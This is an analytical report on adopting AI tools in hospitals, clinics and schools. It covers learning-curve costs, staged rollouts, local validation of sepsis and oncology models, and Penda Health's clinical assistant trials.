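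But all the cases were simulations. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they could consult in a hospital, and the study could not measure whether patients would have recovered sooner. A hospital also cannot assume that giving doctors an AI will raise their performance to the AI's level. In the 2024 trial, a chatbot outscored doctors by 16 percentage points, but giving doctors the chatbot raised their scores by only two points. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients in emergency waiting rooms at a Boston hospital. The simulated results are a good reason to run that test quickly, but they are too weak a basis for relying on the system before the test results are available.

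### When delay costs more than learning

Waiting does not make a learning period any cheaper in itself, because staff begin at case 1 whenever they start. A delay reduces harm only if somebody uses the time to lower the curve, for example by training staff, redesigning the workflow or fixing the tool. It is worth it if:

errors that preparation prevents > months of delay × cases per month × (old error rate − error rate of experienced users)

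Suppose each of the 200 users in the invented example handles ten cases a month. Once experienced, they together make as many as ten fewer errors a month than with the old method, so each month of delay allows up to ten errors that could have been prevented. If a month of training removed all 11 extra errors, it would prevent about as many errors as the delay allowed. If the institution took a year to arrange the same training, it could allow 120 errors to avoid 11.

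How an institution uses a delay therefore matters more than how long the delay lasts. In the English chest-scan programme, the hazard checks uncovered real problems, but months of contract disputes did not help staff learn to use the software. Some preparation needs no delay, because the institution can supervise the first cases after launch and coach staff during live use. Such coaching seems to have helped when the company Penda Health used an AI assistant in its Kenyan clinics.

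Speed matters most where the existing service is poor. If the old error rate in the example were 4%, users would do better than that from their first case, so there would be no extra harm while they learned. A clinic with no specialist, or a legal advice service that turns most people away, may be in this position. Its managers should compare the tool with the help people get now, which may be none. A well-run department with a low error rate has less to gain from hurrying and is more likely to do harm by it.

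The total also does not show who is harmed. People whose cases come early take the extra risk, while those who come later get most of the benefit. Having 26 fewer errors by case 100 does not help somebody harmed at case 3. Gibbs and Auerbach argue that hospitals and insurers should make sure surgeons have enough experience, because patients generally cannot judge this for themselves. People generally cannot judge whether their doctor or caseworker has enough experience with an AI tool either. Their lack of choice is a reason to spend more on protecting early cases than the totals alone would justify, especially where somebody could die or lose their home because of an error.

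### Starting with a small group

In the example so far, the tool ends up better than the old method, but a buyer cannot know that it will. In a staged rollout, one group starts first and the others follow if that group does well. This limits the damage from a bad tool but delays the benefit of a good one.

Suppose the tool in the example might settle at a disappointing 2% instead of 1%, and the institution won't know which for five months, until each user has had 50 cases. It can start all 200 users at once, or start 20 and keep the other 180 on the old method until it knows.

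| | Tool settles at 1% | Tool settles at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 start together | The benefit comes sooner | About 75 extra errors before the institution stops |
| 20 start and 180 wait | Up to 45 prevented errors given up | About 8 extra errors |

Starting small prevents about 68 errors if the tool is bad but leads to up to 45 more if it is good. On these figures, starting small is safer when the chance of a bad tool is above about 40%. A buyer with strong evidence from a similar institution might reasonably put the chance below that and start everyone together.

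However, the first group can also make the tool safer for everyone else by supervising later users. If its members catch half the errors in the first five cases of each of the other 180 users, they prevent about ten errors, and the threshold falls to about one in three. They can also find awkward handovers and missing procedures while only a few cases are at risk. Seattle had this advantage because Pittsburgh had gone first, which amounted to an unplanned staged rollout across the two hospitals.

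Rare errors are hard to measure with a small group. In five months, the 20 users handle 1,000 cases and would make about 15 errors with the good tool or 23 with the bad one. Chance could easily shift either count by four, so the institution might expand a bad tool or drop a good one. It will learn more if it also counts the mistakes that reviewers caught in time, which are more common. A control chart, which helps separate real changes from chance variation, can then give an earlier warning.

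Volunteers probably learn faster than their colleagues, so a pilot made up only of volunteers will give too high a value for b. A mix of keen and reluctant staff gives a better forecast. If managers randomly choose the order in which the remaining teams start, they can fairly compare the teams already using the tool with those still waiting.

Some systems are difficult to introduce in stages. If half a hospital's wards enter orders on a computer and the other half use paper, staff can lose track of a patient's drugs when the patient moves between them. Switching every ward at once may then be safer, with extra staff on duty and a way to go back to the old system. Many AI tools are easier to introduce in stages because they only add advice to existing work, so wards that get the tool later can work as before until it arrives.

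Before the first group starts, the institution should also set a date for deciding about the second. Otherwise the pilot may continue without a decision. In the example, an institution that stays at 20 users goes through a learning period but gets only a tenth of the benefit.

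## Testing the system on local cases before relying on it

Local validation means testing a system on the adopting organisation's own cases before relying on it. It can reveal a bad tool, or the wrong settings on a good one, before anyone acts on the output. A staged rollout can also show that a tool is bad, but only after staff have used it in their work.

Vendors usually have their own test results, but these may not hold elsewhere, partly because patients differ. Benoît Rizk, who leads medical innovation at a network of Swiss imaging centres, says in AuntMinnieEurope's *The five-year experiment* that a model trained on tuberculosis data from African populations may not suit Norwegian patients. Records also differ because hospitals customise the software that holds them. Even at Duke, which built Sepsis Watch from its own records, Sendak and colleagues had to correct for changes in data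 formats when they first connected the system to live data. The vendor and the hospital may also define success differently.

### Reading a test result

Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients and sorts their risk scores into three bands. The counts are invented.

| Score | Developed sepsis | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| High | 42 | 93 |
| Medium | 14 | 279 |
| Low | 14 | 558 |
| Total | 70 | 930 |

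Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. If the hospital sends alerts only for high scores, sensitivity is 42/70, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis that the system flags, here 93/930, or 10%. Even at that rate, 93 of the 135 alerts are false, so staff find sepsis in only 31% of the patients they check.

The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how common sepsis is. At a hospital where 20 patients in 1,000 develop it, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate give 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Only 11% of alerts are correct, although the model is just as good at distinguishing patients who develop sepsis from those who don't.

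Vendors often quote the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. In the table, the patient with sepsis is in a higher band 66% of the time and in the same band 24% of the time:

AUROC = 0.66 + 0.24/2 = 0.78

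The AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets the alert threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold to include medium scores, sensitivity rises to 80% and false alarms quadruple to 372, but the AUROC stays at 0.78. A ward therefore cannot tell from the AUROC how many alerts it will receive or how many cases it will miss.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

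Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold, the model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. In most of the 843 cases, doctors had given antibiotics promptly anyway. The model found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not been treated in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

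University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap in accuracy to how sepsis was defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

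Michigan's result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies of the model and finds an AUROC of 0.65, though results differed between sites far more than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. Those hospitals presumably had the most to gain from a good alert.

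In 2022 Epic released a second version. It replaced the original formula with a model built from many decision trees and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment.

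| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time Epic's own figure, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to what outsiders found. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one beat it at every site. But with Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

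The last row of the table also affects the sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the sepsis criteria during that time. At Michigan, the alert caught 60% of the remaining 70% of cases, or 42% of all cases. Doctors may have recognised many of the early cases without help, but a hospital that expected the alert to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases would be expecting too much.

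The test may also have made the model look more accurate than it was. The alerts were live at the time, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them. A hospital buying its first sepsis alert can still test it this way. The study also didn't test whether the new version affected death rates, so we don't know whether better predictions saved lives.

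In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and its developers measured success by how often its recommendations matched doctors' choices. Lobentanzer reports that IBM publicised agreement of up to 96% with a panel of specialists on lung cancer. In a later Korean study of colon cancer, Watson's recommendation matched the doctors' choice in 48.9% of cases. Agreement rose to 65.8% when the researchers also counted treatments Watson listed as "for consideration".

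Often more than one treatment is reasonable, and the strict count scores a sensible alternative as a failure. But a system can raise its score on the looser count by listing more options, and one that listed every plausible treatment would agree with almost everybody. A buyer should ask for both figures.

The Korean result shows that local conditions matter, though it does not disprove IBM's figure, which covered different cancers. Agreement fell to about 20% among patients aged 70 and over, and Lobentanzer attributes the poor match partly to differences in treatment guidelines, patients and insurance coverage. Agreement is also a weak measure of quality, because Watson could have been right when it disagreed with the doctors, and both could have been wrong when they agreed.

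### Running a local test

The institution should choose the outcome before anyone sees results. Ideally, this is the event it wants to prevent, dated early enough for staff to act, but sometimes that event takes too long to observe. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, tested two models at Stanford that predict which patients are likely to die within a year, so that doctors can discuss their wishes with them. The researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years. This was much quicker than waiting to see who died, but it measured agreement with doctors, as the Watson studies did. A law firm could use research questions that its lawyers have already answered, and a benefits office could use decisions that have been through appeal.

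Past records are the easiest place to start, provided the test uses only information that was available at the time. The next step is shadow mode, in which the system runs on live data but the treating team doesn't see its warnings. This matters because live data can arrive late, incomplete or in an unexpected format. Shadow mode also raises an ethical problem, since a hidden warning may be correct. At Duke, clinicians reviewed high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay and had instructions to contact the treating team if a patient needed immediate action.

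Overall results can hide a group that the system serves badly. Among cancer inpatients at Stanford, a model supplied by Epic flagged 27% of the people whose doctors thought they might die within a year, but none of the 13 Hispanic men among them. Comparing results by sex alone would not have revealed this. With only 13 cases, the true rate for Hispanic men could be as high as about 25%, close to the overall figure. But the model's scores for Hispanic men were also too low. Doctors thought nine times as many of them might die within a year as the scores implied, compared with three times as many among all cancer inpatients. That is reason enough to collect more cases before relying on the model for this group.

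As at Duke, the threshold depends on how many alerts staff can handle. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues ran Duke's model on past records from Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. At its largest emergency department, a very low threshold would have caught almost every case but produced 147 alerts a day, with only about one in 47 correct. A higher threshold would have made one alert in five correct and still caught more than three-quarters of cases. Valan and colleagues recommend settling the threshold only after a silent trial in which frontline staff judge whether the flagged patients are worth reviewing.

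Before the trial starts, managers should also agree what result would stop the project, because after months of work they'll be tempted to explain away a bad one. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care assesses every proposed AI system. The assessment includes a simulation of how much benefit remains once staff capacity runs short, a financial projection and interviews about ethical problems. The assessors then recommend whether to proceed and, if they advise against it, say what changes could alter their view. Of the first six systems they assessed, two had moved on to planning and implementation.

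### How many cases are enough

The number of true cases limits how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the test needs about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity near 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 96 true cases of sepsis (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01). If 7% of patients develop sepsis, as in the first Michigan study, that requires about 1,370 patients (96 / 0.07). The Michigan hospital would have admitted that many in under two weeks, but a hospital with ten admissions a day would need four and a half months.

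Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes four times as many patients, about 5,490. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the 96 cases, the estimate of the system's sensitivity for that group has a margin of more than 30 points either way. The hospital then has to collect extra cases from that group or accept that the test can detect only a very large difference.

The same calculation helps with the stopping rule. Suppose managers require the alert to catch at least half of all cases. If it catches 50 of 96, the true rate could easily be below half. It has to catch about 58 before they can be reasonably confident that it meets the minimum.

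Duke reviewed 50 high-risk cases, all of them patients the system had flagged. A review of that size can show what share of alerts are correct, to within about 14 percentage points at worst, but not how many cases the system missed, because those patients weren't flagged.

Some cases will also be unusable. At Stanford, Lu and colleagues lost 25% to 45% of the doctors' answers for hospital patients when they tried to match them to predictions and patient details. A hospital that expected to lose 45% would need to start with about 175 true cases to end up with 96.

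### What testing costs

The Stanford audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time in each of three departments. Preparing and analysing data took 48 hours, and working out the sample size took 15. Asking doctors for their answers took 24 hours, and so did organising chocolates as a reward, while the doctors needed only about seven hours to answer. Lu and colleagues think they could repeat the work in 75 hours now that they have written the code. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, the original audit would cost $11,500 per department. The audit took eight to ten months, mostly because people had other work to do.

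Duke's 8,000 hours cover designing, building and introducing Sepsis Watch as well as testing it, so they are not comparable to Stanford's figure. Nor is the nearly $220,000 that Duke's innovation team estimated for putting an earlier, simpler model into use. A hospital that buys a finished product should expect its testing effort to be closer to Stanford's if, like Stanford, it already has patient records in a standard format and staff who can query them.

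Many hospitals have neither. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Stanford's audit suggests he was too pessimistic about large academic centres, but he may well have been right about most others.

A small hospital can still run a narrower test. To measure sensitivity, it can take its last 96 confirmed cases and have the vendor run the system on the records as they stood before diagnosis. Another 96 patients without the condition would show whether the false-alarm rate is nearer 10% or 30%. This takes 192 records instead of 1,370, but the hospital then has to use its own prevalence to work out the share of alerts that are correct, as in the invented example. It should choose the cases and define the outcome itself,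 since the vendor has an interest in a good result. A short period in shadow mode would then show whether the live connection works.

A hospital can also get help from outside experts. Summa Health's test of Sepsis Watch involved Duke's innovation team and an outside company. Such partners may have their own stake in the result, so it helps if someone at the hospital reads a sample of the records.

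### Does every hospital have to repeat the test?

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. Its recommendations include testing on local data, asking vendors for information about bias and for model cards (short summaries of how a model works and performs), and auditing regularly for bias, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). Hospitals should also ask how the vendor validated the system and whether the vendor can validate it locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*.

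The guidance is voluntary, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. CHAI says that each organisation can interpret "appropriate local validation" flexibly. This flexibility makes the guidance workable for small hospitals, but a hospital that ran a three-month silent trial and one that only read the vendor's report could both say they had followed it. The Joint Commission and CHAI planned to add more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

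Some people who do this work think repeating it everywhere is wasteful. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"*, estimate that the redundant effort of introducing one algorithm at every US hospital would cost nearly $40 million. At their figure of $220,000 per site, that would pay for only about 180 hospitals, so they must be assuming a much lower cost at other sites. The estimate also covers the whole introduction, not just the testing, and most of the money would go on connecting the system to each hospital's records, which hospitals must do even if they skip the test.

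Sepsis Watch is better evidence for the objection. In 205,005 encounters at Summa Health's four emergency departments, Duke's model had an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960, at least as good as in most of its tests at Duke. A hospital that trusted Duke's figures would have been right about how well the model ranks patients, but could still have been wrong about how useful the alerts would be. At a threshold that made one alert in five correct, the model would have caught only 27% of cases at a small standalone department, where its AUROC was highest, compared with 76% at the main department, where its AUROC was lower. Sepsis was probably rarer at the standalone site.

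Skipping the test can waste more time than running it. In the Michigan study, the first Epic model produced about 6,100 false alarms over ten and a half months. If nurses had spent five minutes checking each one, they would have spent about 510 hours, more than four times as long as an average Stanford audit takes, and they would have kept losing that time every year.

Hospitals can share much of the work and still check the system locally. One competent group can write the code, define the outcome and test whether the model works at all. Rizk's Swiss network divides the work similarly. It relies on outside platforms for validated tools because, he says, regulatory validation is not feasible in-house on a large scale. It then runs each tool in shadow mode and at a single site before a wider rollout. Each hospital still has to find out for itself whether its data reach the system correctly,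 how many alerts its staff will get, and which of its patients the system misses.

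## Training staff and fitting the tool to the work

A tool can pass its local tests and still do little good if staff ignore its advice or receive it after they have acted. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, had both problems with its AI assistant. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has had three years of training and a year of supervised work. Officers may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

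### An assistant that waited to be asked

In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a language-model assistant, to its electronic records. A clinician who wanted a second opinion clicked a button during the visit and chose which part of the notes to have checked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this first version in about 60% of visits. That was probably a late peak. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* (2026) covers all 258,106 visits over the first eight months, when use rose from 4% to 47% and averaged 21.7%. It attributes some of the low use to overconfidence, since clinicians who are sure of a diagnosis see no reason to ask for a second opinion.

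Clinicians who asked the tool for advice often left their notes unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from mid-2024. In 62% of them, the clinician had changed nothing after seeing the advice. The physicians judged the advice actively harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that was absent from the final version.

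Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice. At a rate of 7.8%, they should have found about eight, and the chance of finding none is roughly 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harmful. An institution whose staff judge its own tool should therefore have an outsider rate some of the same cases.

### Getting the advice to clinicians in time

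Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask it for feedback. From January 2025, AI Consult ran in the background of every visit and showed its assessment as a traffic light. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but they still made the decision.

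Penda tried several ways of timing the checks. It first considered running them when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda instead ran a check whenever the clinician moved on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. In testing, acknowledging a red alert also counted as moving on, which set off a check of half-written notes, and clinicians got one pop-up after another.

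When too many alerts do not matter, staff stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Early versions of AI Consult gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have changed how Penda's clinicians worked too drastically. Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. It also added the green tick after testing, because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case a warning was coming.

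### Faults that appeared only in live use

Penda found other faults only after the launch on 30 January 2025, when it sent people to watch clinicians at every clinic. With many clinicians using the tool at once, responses had become so slow that the advice often came too late. Engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool sometimes failed to run when it should have, and that it flagged missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take.

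One problem was that some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, so a patient could be collecting medicines before the clinician had entered the prescription and AI Consult had checked it. Penda coached these clinicians to write notes during the visit, which was a major change for some of them.

Launching AI Consult before its alerts worked properly may have contributed to a death. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the comparison group, whose clinicians could not see the alerts at all, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had flagged the need for a closer examination. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths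 potentially preventable. The young adult might have lived if every clinician had been given the tool sooner.

Google had run into similar trouble in Thailand with an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. In the laboratory, the system had performed about as well as specialists. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers studied how nurses used it at 11 clinics. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs from the first six months as too poor to assess, many of them because of bad lighting. Patients whose photographs were rejected were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections delayed other patients. The technology is now dated, but its failures had little to do with how well it recognised disease, and training the nurses would not have fixed the lighting or the connections.

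### Training with and without coaching

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, a total of 57 people. The other 49 worked as before, with AI Consult running in the background but not showing them its output. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits up to 18 April 2025, though the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579. They had 108 outside physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, check the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

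Clinicians received training at the start of the first month and then used the tool without further support. In March, Penda began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic acted as champions, explaining what the tool was good and bad at and coaching people individually. Managers told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers, which surprised many of them. Managers also publicly recognised people and clinics that used the tool well.

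| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (training only) | Reduction from March (with coaching) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |

All the reductions are relative to clinicians without the tool in the same period. The 4.3% reduction in treatment errors in the first month could easily be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from an 11.1% reduction to a 3.0% increase. The later 12.7% reduction is clearer, with treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without. Rates that high suggest the physicians applied a strict standard, and most of these errors presumably did no lasting harm.

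Penda's main measure of use was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts did barely better than those who couldn't. By the end it had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool but was still about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also came to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, but did not fall in the other group.

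Coaching may not explain the whole improvement from 4.3% to 12.7%, because Penda also made the tool faster and removed many of the irrelevant alerts during the first month. The clinicians also had a month's practice by March and might have improved without coaching. A rough calculation from the published ranges suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. For errors in choosing tests, the reduction was slightly smaller after coaching began.

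The fall in unresolved alerts is stronger evidence that something about the deployment worked, because the comparison group rules out a general change at the clinics. But it doesn't show how much of the fall came from coaching and how much from improvements to the software. To find out, Penda would have had to finish the software first and then coach a random half of the clinicians who used it.

If coaching did explain the whole difference, the delay in starting it was costly. Clinicians with the tool handled 8,201 visits in the first month. Had they achieved the later reduction from the first day, about 390 fewer of those visits would have involved a treatment error:

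8,201 × 0.57 × (0.127 − 0.043) ≈ 390

This is an upper limit, since coaching takes time to work and could not have made slow alerts arrive sooner.

Coaching also did not work for everyone. The best tenth of clinicians went from leaving red alerts unresolved in 20% of visits to almost never doing so. The worst tenth slipped back towards the end, while Penda was still coaching, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians were disengaged in general. A good average can therefore hide a few people who have hardly changed how they work and whose patients get little benefit from the tool.

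The better results also took more time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A clinician with 30 patients a day would need about 8.2 hours instead of 6.5. If the clinic did not allow for the extra time, its staff would have a good reason to click past the alerts.

Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the physicians who looked for errors relied only on those notes. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

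### Did patients recover more often?

A randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics tested whether AI Consult affected patient outcomes. It began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended, and ran until July. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

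Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, while the adjusted odds were lower, because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the busiest clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If failures were more common at such clinics, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

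So the trial was inconclusive about whether the tool helps more patients recover. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be anywhere from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

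The trial did find better notes. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and more often rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the tool. The trial found no clear difference on specific tasks, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure. The reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare one.

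The trial does not show whether patients would benefit if clinicians acted on more of the good advice, which is perhaps the most important question it leaves open. Agweyu and colleagues deliberately added no incentives to use the tool. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, expert reviewers rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, yet officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The reviewers thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The trial therefore tested the tool as people ordinarily use it, without intensive coaching.

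The trial may also have understated the tool's usefulness because of the previous rollout. Many of the same clinicians presumably took part in both studies, so some in the trial's control group may already have learned from the alerts in the spring. Newer models may also give better advice than the one in the trial, though officers could ignore that advice too.

A clinic network considering such a tool can reasonably expect better notes and probably some better decisions, but it shouldn't yet promise that more patients will recover. The model cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic spending fell by 15 cents, but these figures leave out the staff time spent on coaching and redesign.

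### AI tutors with opposite results

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in schools, all published in 2026, had very different results. One possible reason is that teachers gave students different amounts of direction.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Teachers with and without Gemini had five to six hours of training. Those with Gemini used it in half of their mathematics lessons. They wrote the opening questions, set students to work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, though the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Students who were already strong at mathematics gained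 most.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website during daily remedial sessions and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The typical student wrote to Khanmigo on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

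Access to an AI tutor seems to have hurt students' performance at a large US university. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Sections with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, and their students' activity on the course website was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, though this estimate is less certain. Students may have used the tutor instead of doing readings and exercises that would have taught them more.

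Teacher involvement can explain only part of this pattern. The Tennessee trial's registration, *AI-Powered Tutoring*, called for mandatory teacher training, a project manager and weekly progress meetings. This support probably helped get students practising, but they still had to choose to ask the tutor for help. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students did not detectably write more. Penda's clinicians had likewise ignored many pop-up alerts until coaching began and the alerts improved.

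The trials differed in other ways that could matter as much. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so an AI tutor had more to add. In Tennessee, many students in the comparison group were using other practice software. The university trial measured course grades, while the other two used standard tests. Google ran the trial of its own product, although an outside company wrote and administered the tests.

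Studies that vary the support and keep the software the same are better evidence. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal worked with 83 boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy, without an AI tutor. They varied how much help schools got in fitting it into the day, and found that strong support led to large learning gains. Support can also take very little effort. In a Chilean trial described in J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, some students received three emails before their final exam explaining how to use a course chatbot as a tutor, such as by asking for practice questions and step-by-step guidance. Their exam scores rose by 0.22 standard deviations.

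These studies suggest that managers should spend less effort persuading people to open a tool and more showing them what to do with it. A law firm that counts how many lawyers log in to a research assistant each week could miss that they don't know how to use it, since 96% of the Tennessee students had tried Khanmigo at least once.

### A training plan

Penda trained people, fixed the tool and then coached, while half its clinicians used the tool throughout. A safer order is to fix the tool with a small first group, then coach everyone else from the day they start using it. Coaching people to obey alerts that are still faulty would waste their time and could lead them to follow bad advice.

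| Stage | What to do | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Watch staff at work and find the last moment at which advice can still change a decision. Test the tool with as many simultaneous users as it will have in live work. | Advice arrives before that moment, even at busy times |
| First small group | Sit with users at each site. Remove irrelevant alerts. Record whether each serious alert appeared and whether anyone acknowledged it. | Serious alerts appear reliably, and users reject few of them as unhelpful |
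| Training for each new group | Practise on local cases, including some in which the tool is wrong. Explain who is accountable for the decision. | Each person has accepted good advice and rejected bad advice |
| First two or three months of use | Have champions coach colleagues. Show people their own figures. Allow extra time per case. | The group meets the readiness measure |
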